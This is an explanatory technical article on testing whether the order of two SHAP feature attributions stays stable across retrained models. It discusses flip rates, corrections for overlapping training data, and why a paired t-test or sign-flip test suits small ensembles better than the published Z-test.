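# Testing whether the ranking of two feature attributions survives retraining

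## Why the ranking of two features can change when a model is retrained

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature contributes to a machine-learning model's predictions. For example, the features might be income and existing debts in a model that predicts loan defaults, or the perimeter and area of cell nuclei in a model that predicts whether a tumour is malignant. Analysts compute one attribution per feature, sort the features from highest to lowest, and read the result as a ranking of their importance to the model. Companies use such rankings to choose features for production systems, and biomedical researchers use them to form hypotheses. The rankings also appear in documents that regulators read.

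Each feature ranking describes one trained model. Because training involves random choices, a second run of the same procedure can produce a model that predicts just as well but reverses the order of two features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found such reversals in 52 of the 77 public datasets they examined. A statistical test on a set of retrained models can assess whether the order of a particular pair would survive retraining.

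### From SHAP values to a ranking

The standard example of a feature attribution is the SHAP value (SHapley Additive exPlanation), from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It measures how much a feature contributes to a single prediction. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features of the case one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The change depends on which features were revealed earlier, so a feature's SHAP value is the average change it produces over all possible orders.

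A toy model in Lundberg, Erion and Lee's *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) predicts a disease risk of 90 for a patient with fever and a cough, 10 for a cough alone, and 0 otherwise. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average prediction is 25. For a patient with both symptoms, learning of the fever first raises the expected prediction from 25 to 45, and learning of the cough then raises it to 90, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 45. In the other order, cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Averaged over the two orders, fever gets 30 and cough gets 35, which add up to the 65-point difference between this patient's prediction and the average.

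Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution method has that adding-up property and two others: a feature missing from the input gets zero attribution, and a feature never loses attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof leaves open how to define the expected prediction when some features are unknown, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes that choice as consequential in itself. More important for rankings, the adding-up property holds within one fixed model, so it doesn't limit how far the values can move when retraining produces a different model.

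The usual way to measure a feature's importance to the whole model is to average its absolute SHAP value over all cases. Without the absolute value, positive and negative contributions would cancel. Over the four kinds of patient in the toy model, the average is 25 for cough and 20 for fever, so cough ranks first. According to its documentation, SHAP's *bar plot* uses the same measure of global importance and shows at most ten features by default. From here on, "attribution" means this mean absolute SHAP value unless stated otherwise.

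### What differs between two retrainings

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and changing it changes the random choices made during training. In a neural network, the seed typically determines the initial weights. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees. Its randomness comes mainly from subsampling. Row subsampling gives each tree a random share of the training cases, and column subsampling gives it a random share of the features.

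When both kinds of subsampling are off, changing the seed has no effect on the model. This is the default in XGBoost, a popular boosting library, whose documentation lists both shares as 1. Caraker and colleagues, who mistakenly give the default share of rows as 0.8, trained 50 XGBoost models without subsampling and got identical rankings from all 50. If two features keep their order through retrainings like these, that is not evidence that their order is stable.

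Retraining can also use a new sample of data. In a second paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads crossed seven data samples with seven model seeds, using synthetic features with a correlation of 0.9 within groups. For a single tuned model, the data sample accounted for 38% of the variance in attributions and the model seed for 41%. An analyst who varies only one of them therefore sees only part of the instability.

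This matters because the data usually don't single out one best model. Many models can fit the data well, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) notes that it is then unclear which of them to interpret. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose training loss is below some threshold, and studies the importance of features across the whole set. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) ranked features by mean absolute SHAP value in the ten best models on each of 81 datasets. In one case, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh of twenty in another, though the models had nearly identical accuracy.

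Retraining with new seeds produces only some of the equally accurate models. Two features can keep the same order in every model that a training procedure produces and still be reversed in an equally accurate model that the procedure would never produce. The tests in the following sections cover only repeated runs of one training procedure.

### How correlated features trade places

Suppose the perimeter and the area of a cell nucleus carry almost the same information about a tumour. A model needs that information only once and can take it from either feature. According to XGBoost's guide to feature importance, if two features are perfectly correlated, about half of the independent trees in a random forest use each one, so the importance is divided between them. In boosting, each new tree is fitted to the residuals, the part of the outcome that earlier trees did not predict. Once a split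 on perimeter has removed the shared information from the residuals, area has little left to explain, so the importance goes to perimeter. The guide adds that reality is not always that simple.

Suppose perimeter and area have a correlation of 0.9 and contribute equally to the outcome, and each boosting step fits a straight line on one feature and adds a tenth of it to the model (a learning rate of 0.1). After one step on perimeter, the gain still available from perimeter falls to 81% of its original value, and the gain available from area falls to 83%, even though the model has not used area. With a learning rate of 1, the gain available from area would fall to 1%.

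The same calculation shows that this explanation is incomplete. After that first step, area is slightly ahead, so the next step would use area, and the two features would keep alternating without either building up a lead. Caraker and colleagues, who call the concentration of importance on a feature chosen early "first-mover bias", concede this in an appendix. Their worked example avoids the problem by making the outcome depend on only one feature. In that example, the gain from the true cause is about 1.23 times the gain from its correlate after the first step. But checking the algebra shows that the ratio was already 1.23 before that step, so the example doesn't show that being chosen first gives a feature an advantage.

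The lasting lead must therefore come from something that straight-line boosting lacks. Caraker and colleagues suggest threshold splits, trees with several levels, and column subsampling, which lets one feature gain a few more early splits by chance. They did observe the effect in a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9, where the top feature's share grew steadily as they added trees to a single model. The share stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the attributions. In another comparison, a single model of about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings at every level of correlation, but this result is harder to interpret because it held even at zero correlation and the model also predicted worse than the alternatives.

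Neural networks have no first split, but their random initial weights seem to have a similar effect. In 20 networks that Caraker and colleagues trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, the ranking of the largest perimeter and the largest area of the nuclei had a reversal rate of 40%.

Two features are likely to swap ranks when they are both highly correlated and similarly important. With XGBoost, the same two breast cancer features (correlation 0.98) had a reversal rate of 48%, close to chance, while mean area and mean concave points (correlation 0.82) had a rate of 2%, because one of them is clearly more important than the other. Those pairs also differ in correlation, so a synthetic credit dataset from *The Attribution Impossibility* provides clearer evidence. Income and credit score, with a correlation of 0.98, never reversed in 25 models, while credit score and years of employment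 reversed 12% of the time despite a lower correlation of 0.92. In real lending data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but kept a stable order, with age contributing about three times as much.

Frequent reversals among features that matter to the model therefore require both correlation and similar importance. Correlation lets credit shift between the two features from one model to the next, and similar importance lets a small shift change their order. Features that contribute almost nothing, however, can swap places because of noise alone. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which compared rankings of 47 features over 190 pairs of seeds, traces much of the instability of its tree models to such features. The top five features of those models were more stable than those of a neural network.

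### Measuring how unstable a pair is

As a running example, suppose an analyst trains the same model with five seeds and computes the attributions of two features, A and B, for each trained model.

| Retrained model | Feature A | Feature B | D = A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

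The last column shows the attribution difference, D, the attribution of one feature minus that of the other in the same model. The sign of D shows which feature ranks higher. A ranks higher in four models and B in one.

These five numbers are a sample from the values of D in all the models that the training procedure could produce. The mean gap is the average of D over all those models, and the standard deviation of D measures how much the difference varies from one retrained model to the next. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the absolute mean gap divided by the standard deviation. In the example, the average of D is 0.05 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.044, so the estimated SNR is about 1.15. Training more models would make this estimate more precise but would not change the true SNR, which depends on the training procedure and the data.

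The flip rate, q, is the share of retrained models that put the two features in the less common order, so it can't exceed one half. Here, one of the five models reverses the order, so the observed flip rate is 20%. This figure is rough, because one more reversal would have doubled it.

The flip rate q, the share of retrainings that give the less common order, differs from the chance that two independent retrainings disagree about the order. That chance is 2q(1 − q), since either of the two can give the less common order while the other gives the common one. A flip rate of 10% therefore means an 18% chance of disagreement. Caraker and colleagues use "flip rate" for both quantities. In their survey of datasets it is the share of models in the minority, and in their formula for boosted trees it is the chance that two models disagree. The two quantities are equal at one half, which makes the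 slip hard to notice, but they differ at lower flip rates. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, they report opposite orders in 48% of seed pairs, which for a single pair of features would correspond to a flip rate of 40%.

### What a statistical test can get wrong

With only five models, the average of D will almost never be exactly zero, even when the mean gap is zero. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a definite claim that the data may contradict. Here the usual null hypothesis is that the mean gap is zero, so neither feature has the higher attribution on average.

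The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as the actual data, if the null hypothesis is true. Under the simpler null hypothesis that each order of the two features is equally likely, five models would split four to one or five to nil in 12 of 32 equally likely outcomes. A four-to-one split therefore has a p-value of 0.375. By convention, analysts often reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so this split is far from enough to reject it.

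A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which here means declaring a mean gap when there is none. With a valid test at the 0.05 threshold, this error occurs in at most 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true.

Power is the probability that the test detects a gap of a given size. It rises with the SNR and the number of models. A test with 30% power misses a real gap seven times in ten, so an analyst who fails to reject the null hypothesis has learned very little and has not shown that the two features are tied.

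Feature A can have a higher attribution than B on average, over all the models the procedure could produce, and still rank below B in many individual models. The Z-test of Caraker and colleagues compares the average of D with its standard error, so it tests which feature is higher on average, not how often a single retraining would reverse the order. With a thousand retrained models, the test could leave no reasonable doubt that A is higher on average even if B were ahead in 400 of them.

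## Obtaining attributions that a test can use

The mean gap is undefined until the analyst specifies the training procedure. One analyst may retrain with new seeds and find feature A ahead of B, while another retrains on new data and finds no gap, and both can be right. The analyst also has to keep irrelevant noise out of D and check whether the retrained models are independent of one another, because the usual standard error is correct only if they are.

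### What to vary between retrainings

The narrowest way to retrain is to change only the seed and keep the data and all other settings fixed. The population then consists of the models that this procedure could have produced from this dataset. This suits a company that wants to know whether another run would have given the same ranking. A researcher who wants to publish the claim that perimeter matters more than area should also vary the training data, because the claim extends to patients at other hospitals.

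An analyst can also vary the hyperparameters, such as the number of trees and their depth, to cover models that other competent people might have built. But the mean gap then depends on which settings the analyst chooses to include and how often each is used.

Caraker and colleagues repeated their survey on eight datasets with three XGBoost configurations, counting a dataset as unstable if any correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%. Five datasets were unstable with 50 trees of depth 4, four with 100 trees of depth 8, and six with 200 trees of depth 2 and a higher learning rate. Four were unstable under every configuration, two under none, and two under only some. The settings hardly mattered in a separate sweep of 27 configurations on synthetic data, where the most influential one, the number of trees, changed the flip rate by about two percentage points. But the flip rate in that sweep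 never fell below 38.7%, and when a pair's ranking is already that close to random, its flip rate has little room to change.

Data preparation is also part of the recipe. In synthetic data with a correlation of 0.8, Caraker and colleagues found 7 of 20 correlated pairs unstable when the two outcomes were equally common, and all 20 unstable when one outcome was five times as common as the other. In a similar dataset with a correlation of 0.9, deleting a random 10% of the values raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. An earlier test result may therefore not hold after an analyst rebalances the outcomes or changes how the pipeline handles missing values.

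Successive versions of a production model are not a good sample either. Caraker and colleagues simulated 50 rounds of retraining and added 5% noise to the data each time. The rank correlation with the first ranking fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then rose to 0.42 by round 50. A test that treated those versions as interchangeable would count drift in the data as random variation between models.

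The analyst must vary something that changes the model. When XGBoost runs without subsampling and only the seed changes, D never varies, so its standard deviation is zero and computing the Z statistic means dividing by zero. The sample code that Caraker and colleagues supply for their test has this fault, because it gives each of 25 XGBoost models a new seed but never turns subsampling on. The statistic is then infinite or enormous, or undefined if the two attributions are equal. The code warns only when the statistic is below 1.96, so it prints nothing, and a user would conclude that every pair is stable.

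Turning on subsampling restores the variation. But if the company trains its own model without subsampling, the test would apply to a different training procedure, so resampling the training data is better. Either way, it is worth checking first that the retrained models give different predictions.

### Which cases to explain

Mean absolute SHAP is an average over cases, so even the same model gives different values of D on different test sets. In their main experiments, Caraker and colleagues split the data into new training and test sets for every seed. They acknowledge that the variation in D therefore came partly from the models and partly from the cases used to explain them.

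They checked how much this mattered on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, whose 30 features form 435 pairs. When they used a new split for each seed, 162 pairs were unstable. When they fixed the training and test sets and varied only the seed, 102 pairs were unstable. They infer from this that randomness in the models accounts for about 63% of the instability.

That inference is too strong. A new split changes both the training cases and the test cases, so either could explain the difference of 60 pairs, and counts above a threshold don't add up the way variances do. The two counts also seem to use different definitions. The highest flip rate in the second experiment was 0.51, which is too high to be the share of models in the minority but could be the share of model pairs that disagree. With 50 models, disagreement between model pairs exceeds 10% once three models reverse the order, but the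 minority share doesn't exceed 10% until six do. If both counts had used the same definition, the drop from 162 would probably have been larger.

In another experiment on the same data, Caraker and colleagues isolated the effect of the training cases by fixing the seed, turning subsampling off, and training 50 models on different random selections of 80% of the rows. This gave 45 unstable pairs, against 67 when the data stayed fixed and only XGBoost's own subsampling varied. They describe the instability from the data as "comparable or greater", but only the highest single rate was greater (0.509 against 0.470). There were fewer unstable pairs, and the rankings agreed slightly better with one another. Random selections of 80% overlap heavily, so they probably understate how much a fresh group of patients would change the models.

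The counts of 102 and 67 are both for models that differ only in their seeds, so details of the setup can evidently change such a count by a third. The counts are more useful for comparing conditions within one experiment than for measuring how unstable the dataset is.

For a test about the models, the simplest design is to keep one evaluation set out of every training sample and explain every model on it. The result then applies only to the cases in that set, but this matters less if the set is large and typical of the cases of interest. A new evaluation set for each model makes sense when the claim is also meant to cover new cases, but the extra variation lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

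### Noise in the explanations

For tree models, TreeSHAP computes SHAP values from the branches of the trees and, in its usual form, gives the same answer every time. For neural networks, analysts often estimate them. KernelSHAP, a common estimator, runs the model on many combinations of known and unknown features and fills in the unknown ones with values from a background sample of other cases. Changing the background sample changes the attributions, even when the model stays the same.

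Caraker and colleagues measured this noise by explaining one neural network 20 times, each time with a different background sample.

| What varied | Unstable pairs, out of 435 | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Background sample of 50 cases, one network | 47 | 0.03 |
| Background sample of 200 cases, one network | 18 | 0.02 |
| The network itself, 20 retrainings | 380 | 0.28 |

The ranking of the largest perimeter and the largest area never reversed while the network stayed fixed, but it often reversed across the retrained networks. Noise from KernelSHAP therefore can't explain that pair's reversals, and it explains at most a small part of the overall instability on these data.

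The same may not be true of larger datasets. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used one seed for training and another for the background sample, and varied each while holding the other fixed. It compared explanations of individual predictions on four datasets. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than a new background sample on the two small datasets (392 and 988 cases), but the background sample caused more on the two large ones (about 45,000 cases each). A plausible reason is that models trained on more data resemble one another more closely.

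The noise was large enough to change the top-ranked feature. On a large credit-default dataset, Hwang and colleagues explained the predictions of a single transformer neural network five times, each time with a different random background sample of 100 cases. Two explanations of the same prediction disagreed about the top feature 43% of the time. Averaging over thousands of predictions would make a global ranking steadier, but it would not remove the error that the explanations share if they all use the same background sample.

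If each retrained model gets its own background sample, the variance of D is the sum of the variance between models and the variance from the explainer. Explaining each model several times and averaging reduces only the explainer's part. If that part is a quarter as large as the variance between models, removing it completely would reduce the number of models needed for a given precision by a fifth. Twenty explanations of one network still count as one model (M = 1), and a test that treated them as 20 models would measure only the precision of KernelSHAP.

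Noise also inflates mean absolute SHAP values, because random errors push values near zero away from zero in either direction. This inflation is largest for weak features, which tends to narrow the gap between them and stronger ones. Averaging the SHAP values from several explanations before taking absolute values reduces this bias, but averaging the mean absolute values from each explanation does not.

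Using the same background sample for every model removes most of this noise from the spread of D, but any peculiarity of that sample then shifts D in all the models. A large sample limits this shift but makes the attributions take longer to compute. Hwang and colleagues report that explaining 9,000 test cases with 100 background cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and a test would require repeating that computation for every retrained model.

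An option that takes less computation is to summarise the training data by the centres of a few clusters (k-means). In the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, this made repeated explanations agree much better with each other, but often less well with explanations based on all the training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, the three highest-ranked features differed from that reference by more than their threshold in 89% of comparisons with k-means and 6% with random samples. They point out that a compressed background defines a different quantity, so this disagreement is not simply an error. In a test on D, the smaller spread could make a gap between the two features easier to detect, but that gap would belong to a different attribution.

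### Choosing the attribution method

Permutation importance, an alternative to SHAP, measures how much a model's prediction error rises when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found 396 of the 435 feature pairs unstable by permutation importance and 180 by mean absolute SHAP. Approximate versions of two other methods, SAGE and Boruta, gave 401 and 411 unstable pairs.

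They conclude that correlation between features causes the instability, not the attribution method, because 175 of the 180 pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance. But 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance, so about 164 of the 180 would have been unstable under both methods by chance. These figures also imply that 221 of the 255 pairs with a stable order under SHAP were unstable under permutation importance. The two methods' flip rates had a correlation of only 0.46 across pairs. A stable order under one method is therefore weak evidence of a stable order under another.

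In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped between an early and a late stage of training. The most stable network depended on the attribution method. With LayerCAM it was InceptionV3 (an overlap of 0.78, against 0.70 for DenseNet201), and with Grad-CAM++ it was DenseNet201 (0.69, against 0.64 for InceptionV3). ResNet50V2 came last with both methods. The study supports the general point about methods, but it compared stages of training and not models retrained from new seeds, so it is not direct evidence about flip rates.

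The type of model seems to matter too. On the breast cancer data, neural networks had 380 unstable pairs and XGBoost had 162. A report should therefore specify both the attribution measure and the type of model, such as mean absolute SHAP in a boosted tree model.

### When the retrained models share data

The Z-test of Caraker and colleagues requires the retrained models to be independent draws from one population. An analyst who wants to generalise to new data would ideally collect a fresh dataset for every model, but most have only one dataset and train each model on a random part of it. If each part contains 80% of the rows, any two models share 80% of their training rows on average. Any peculiarity of the dataset affects all the models in much the same way, so the values of D are closer together than values from fresh datasets would be.

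Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, addressed the same problem in comparisons of prediction error. Suppose that each value of D has variance σ² and that any two values have correlation ρ. The average of M values then has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M). The sample variance, however, is on average only σ²(1 − ρ), because what the values have in common does not show in their spread. To get the variance of the average, one must therefore multiply the sample variance by

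1/M + ρ/(1 − ρ).

With independent models, ρ is zero and the factor is the usual 1/M. Otherwise ρ is hard to estimate from a single dataset. Nadeau and Bengio substitute the share of the data in the test set, n_test/(n_train + n_test), which turns the factor into

1/M + n_test/n_train.

Suppose the five values of D in the running example came from five random splits into 80% training data and 20% test data. Without the correction, the standard error is 0.0436 × √0.2, or 0.0195, and the average of 0.05 gives a statistic of 2.57. With the correction, the factor under the square root rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, so the standard error rises to 0.0292 and the statistic falls to 1.71. At the cutoff of 1.96 that Caraker and colleagues use, only the uncorrected statistic would count as evidence of a gap.

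The added term does not shrink as M grows. If 100 models gave the same average and standard deviation, the uncorrected statistic would be 11.5 and the corrected one 2.25. Even with unlimited models, the corrected statistic could not exceed twice the estimated SNR, or 2.29 in this example. Retraining more models makes the average for this dataset more precise, but it can't replace new data.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on samples of 300 cases from a letter-recognition dataset, with a classification tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The uncorrected test rejected true null hypotheses far more often than the intended 10%. With the usual proportions of training and test data, the corrected test rejected them at about the intended rate or slightly less often.

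These simulations concerned prediction errors, and the substitute for ρ is harder to justify for attributions. Nadeau and Bengio derive it by assuming that the loss on a test case depends on the case and the size of the training set, but not on which cases the training set contains. The overlap between test sets is then the only source of correlation. For attributions, this means assuming that retraining on other rows makes no difference, which is the point in question. The derivation also requires each model to have its own test set, so it does not cover a design with one fixed evaluation set.

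A rough calculation suggests that the correction can be too small. In the second paper by the same three authors, the data sample accounted for 38% of the variance in attributions. If that part behaves like an average over the training rows, its correlation between two random 80% samples would be 0.8, and ρ would be about 0.30 instead of 0.20. The factor for five models would be 0.64, and the statistic in the example would fall to about 1.44. Where the seed causes most of the variation, ρ is lower and the correction may be too large.

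Nadeau and Bengio also offer a more cautious method that avoids guessing ρ. It randomly splits the data in half, repeats the whole procedure on each half, and estimates the variance from the difference between the two results. They recommend doing this for five to ten random splits, which multiplies the amount of training. The estimate tends to be too high because models trained on less data usually vary more.

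Feature-importance research has adopted the simpler correction. Molnar, Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Relating PDP and PFI to the Data Generating Process*, treat importance as a property of the learning procedure. They refit the model on resampled data, average a feature's permutation importance over the fits, and use the corrected variance for confidence intervals. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) extends this approach to SHAP. According to the paper, the assumptions behind the correction often fail in practice, but the correction still improves the variance estimate. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) offers the correction when it retrains a model on each resample, but not for a single fitted model. These sources deal with one feature at a time. For a pair, the analyst applies the same formula to D.

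No correction is needed when only the seed varies and the data stay fixed. The models share all their training rows, but the dataset is then a fixed part of the recipe, and each seed gives an independent model from that recipe. The same holds for random subsamples if the claim concerns only models trained on subsamples of this dataset. In both cases the result applies only to this dataset, and the two features could rank in the opposite order with data from a different group of patients.

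## Testing whether the average attributions differ

Once the analyst has M independent values of D, they test whether the average is further from zero than chance would usually put it. The main published procedure is the multi-model Z-test of Caraker and colleagues. It works reasonably well with 25 or more models, but with five, the number they recommend for a first check, it finds a gap between tied features more than twice as often as it should.

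### The multi-model Z-test

The test has five steps:

1. Train M models independently and compute both features' attributions in each one.
2. Subtract one attribution from the other within each model, which gives D₁ to D_M.
3. Compute the average of these differences, D̄.
4. Compute their sample standard deviation, s = √(Σ(Dᵢ − D̄)² / (M − 1)).
5. Compute Z = |D̄| / (s/√M), and conclude that the mean gap is not zero if Z is at least 1.96.

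Step 4 divides by M − 1 because dividing by M would underestimate the variance on average. The deviations are measured from the sample average, and their squares never add up to more than the squared deviations from the true mean would. In step 5, s/√M is the standard error, an estimate of how much the average would vary if the analyst repeated the procedure with M new models. The cutoff of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 5% of its probability more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. Taking the absolute value makes the test two-sided, so the analyst doesn't have to predict which feature has the higher average attribution.

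Suppose the five models in the running example differ only in their seeds, so the correction for overlapping data doesn't apply. The squared deviations of the five differences (0.06, −0.02, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.06) from their mean add up to 0.0076. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.0019, and its square root is the standard deviation of 0.0436 used earlier. Z is therefore 2.57, the same as the uncorrected statistic from the previous section. Under the normal distribution, the p-value is about 0.01, so we conclude that feature A has the higher attribution on average.

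In the workflow of Caraker and colleagues, the analyst accepts a pair's order if its test statistic reaches 1.96 and otherwise moves to a larger ensemble of at least 25 models. A type I error therefore leads the analyst to stop early and report an arbitrary order as a finding.

The test assumes that the models are independent draws from one population and that D varies between them, both of which the previous section covered. It also assumes that the average of |D − mean gap|³ is finite, which rules out only distributions with extremely heavy tails. Any attribution with an upper limit satisfies this last assumption.

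This third assumption guarantees little accuracy when there are few models. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values is approximately normal even if the values themselves are not. The Berry–Esseen theorem uses the third moment to bound the error of that approximation. With the constant that Caraker and colleagues use, the bound is at least 0.4748/√M. At M = 5 that is 0.21, so the theorem doesn't rule out an error of 21 percentage points in a probability. A bound below one percentage point would require more than 2,250 models. The actual error is usually much smaller, but that depends on the shape of the distribution of D, which the theorem doesn't provide.

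### Why the test subtracts within each model

An analyst could instead treat the attributions of A and B as two separate samples and compare their averages. That would ignore the fact that each model supplies one value of each. The variance of the difference is

Var(D) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance is positive if the two attributions tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. Correlated features that trade credit have a negative covariance. The covariance can also be positive, for example if some models make more extreme predictions than others and so have larger attributions for every feature.

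Leaving out a negative covariance makes the standard error too small. If the two attributions have equal variances and a correlation of −0.8, the unpaired standard error is about 25% too small, and the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 14% of the time even with unlimited models. With a correlation of +0.8, the unpaired standard error is more than twice the correct size, and the test misses gaps that a paired test would detect. In the running example the covariance is small, so leaving it out would only change the statistic from 2.57 to 2.49.

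The covariance can't be worked out in advance from the properties of SHAP. Caraker and colleagues consider two features whose SHAP values must add up to a fixed total within one model. When one value rises, the other falls by the same amount, which doubles the variance of their difference compared with independent attributions. But they explain that this doesn't carry over to retraining, because the total changes from model to model and taking absolute values breaks the sum. Subtracting within each model removes the need to estimate the covariance separately, because the spread of D already includes it.

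Each model contributes one observation. Five models form ten pairs, but these are not ten independent observations, because each model appears in four of the pairs. Hwang and colleagues give the same warning about their ten comparisons between five runs. A test that treated each pair as an observation would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### The cutoff is too low for a small number of models

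If the values of D are normal, D̄ divided by its true standard error follows the normal distribution exactly. But the analyst doesn't know the true standard error and has to estimate it from the same few models. With five models, the sample standard deviation falls between 35% and 167% of the true value in 95% of samples, and it is too small in 59% of samples. When it is much too small, Z can be large even when the average is close to zero.

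William Gosset, who published as "Student", worked out the correct distribution in 1908. It has heavier tails than the normal distribution, and its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, here M − 1. For five models, the cutoff for a 5% type I error is 2.776 instead of 1.96. The calculations below assume normal data and a single pair of features.

| Number of models, M | Type I error with a cutoff of 1.96 | Cutoff for a type I error of 5% |
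|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.9% | 4.303 |
| 5 | 12.2% | 2.776 |
| 10 | 8.2% | 2.262 |
| 25 | 6.2% | 2.064 |
| 50 | 5.6% | 2.010 |

The correction changes the conclusion in the running example. The statistic is still 2.57, but this is below the new cutoff of 2.776, and the p-value rises from 0.01 to 0.062. The 95% confidence interval for the mean gap is −0.004 to 0.104. With the normal cutoff it would have been 0.012 to 0.088, so the evidence that A is ahead came partly from treating an estimated standard deviation as if it were known.

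Caraker and colleagues describe their diagnostics as "formal hypothesis tests with controlled type I error". The Z-test approximately controls type I error with 25 models, the number in their sample code, but not with the five in their workflow. Their theorem about the test relates Z to the signal-to-noise ratio and the flip rate, but doesn't give how often Z exceeds 1.96 when the mean gap is zero. In a proof about averaged rankings, they say the normal approximation is valid when M is at least 30.

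The error is easy to fix by running a paired t-test on the two columns of attributions in standard statistical software. With five models, the error changes the result only when Z is between 1.96 and 2.776, which happens in about 7% of tests on tied features. In the German credit data example, the features for job type and telephone ownership had a Z of 0.64 with five models, which is below both cutoffs.

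*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) checks error control directly, but for a different source of error, the sampling noise in Shapley estimates that explain a single input. For 30 inputs in each of 60 settings, the study repeated its procedure and counted how often it certified any wrong rank. The share of repetitions with an error never exceeded the chosen threshold, but this control left many rankings undecided. At the 5% threshold, the procedure could not certify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

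### Tests that do not assume a normal distribution

The t-test gives the correct error rate if D is normal. Several older tests don't assume normality, but each has its own null hypothesis.

The sign test uses only the direction of each difference and assumes only that the differences are independent. Its null hypothesis is that both orders are equally likely, the same hypothesis used earlier to calculate the p-value of 0.375 for the four-to-one split.

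The sign-flip permutation test uses the sizes of the differences as well as their signs. Its null hypothesis is that D is distributed symmetrically around zero, so that a difference of 0.06 is as likely as one of −0.06. Given the five sizes, all 32 combinations of plus and minus signs are then equally likely. The test computes the average for every combination and counts how many averages are at least as far from zero as the actual average. Four combinations meet this condition: the actual one, the one with all five differences positive, and these two with every sign reversed. The p-value is therefore 4/32, or 0.125.

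The Wilcoxon signed-rank test has the same null hypothesis but replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks. The one negative difference is the smallest in absolute value, so the p-value is again 0.125. Using ranks limits the influence of a single extreme model.

The symmetric null hypothesis suits this problem well. In the theory of Caraker and colleagues, two features are tied when swapping them leaves the distribution of trained models unchanged. Swapping them also turns D into −D, so D must be symmetric around zero. The sign-flip test therefore never exceeds its stated error rate for tied features, whatever the number of models or the shape of D's distribution. A rejection is harder to interpret for features without this symmetry, because D could have a mean of zero and still be asymmetric.

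| Test | Null hypothesis | What it assumes besides independence | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-test | Mean gap is zero | Enough models for the normal approximation | p = 0.010 |
| Paired t-test | Mean gap is zero | D is normal | p = 0.062 |
| Sign-flip permutation test | D is symmetric around zero | Nothing further | p = 0.125 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | D is symmetric around zero | Nothing further | p = 0.125 |
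| Sign test | Both orders are equally likely | Nothing further | p = 0.375 |
| Bootstrap interval | Mean gap is zero | The sample resembles the population | 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.082 |

The three tests based on signs can't reach the 0.05 threshold with five models. Even if all five differences have the same sign, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Any smaller p-value from five models depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, which five values are too few to check. With six models, the minimum p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, but all six differences must have the same sign to reach it. With seven, the sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests can still reach the threshold with one difference of the opposite sign, if it is the smallest in absolute value. If an analyst had planned seven models from the start and found A ahead by more than 0.02 in both additional models, the p-value would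 be 0.031.

When D is normal, using a test that doesn't assume normality reduces power somewhat. In large samples, the Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more models to match the t-test's power, and the sign test needs about 57% more. For a planned test with ten or more models, it makes sense to use the t-test and check that the sign-flip test gives a similar answer. If the two disagree substantially, the individual values of D are worth examining.

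The bootstrap repeatedly draws five values at random from the observed five, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the draws' averages as a confidence interval. Five values allow only 3,125 possible draws, and using all of them gives an interval from 0.012 to 0.082. This excludes zero, but the interval is too narrow because the bootstrap treats the five observed values as the whole population, which understates the spread, and makes no allowance for the uncertainty in that spread. For normal data and five models, a rough calculation gives a type I error of about 15%, which is worse than the Z-test. If all five differences are positive, no draw can have a negative average, so the interval always excludes zero. These problems are small with 25 or more models.

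A bootstrap for this purpose must also resample the models, because resampling only the cases used to explain one model measures a different uncertainty. Caraker and colleagues tried such a method, Bootstrap SHAP, on synthetic features with a correlation of 0.9. Its flip rate was 18.8%, compared with 18.7% for an ordinary single model. They note that this was expected, because the method was not designed to handle differences between models.

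### When the differences are not normal

Caraker and colleagues used the Shapiro–Wilk test, whose null hypothesis is that a sample comes from a normal distribution, to check whether D is normally distributed on the breast cancer data. They trained 50 boosted tree models and found a p-value above 0.10 for 412 of the 435 feature pairs. If D were exactly normal for every pair, about 44 pairs would have a p-value of 0.10 or less by chance, but only 23 did. So this check gives no reason to distrust the t-test for such models.

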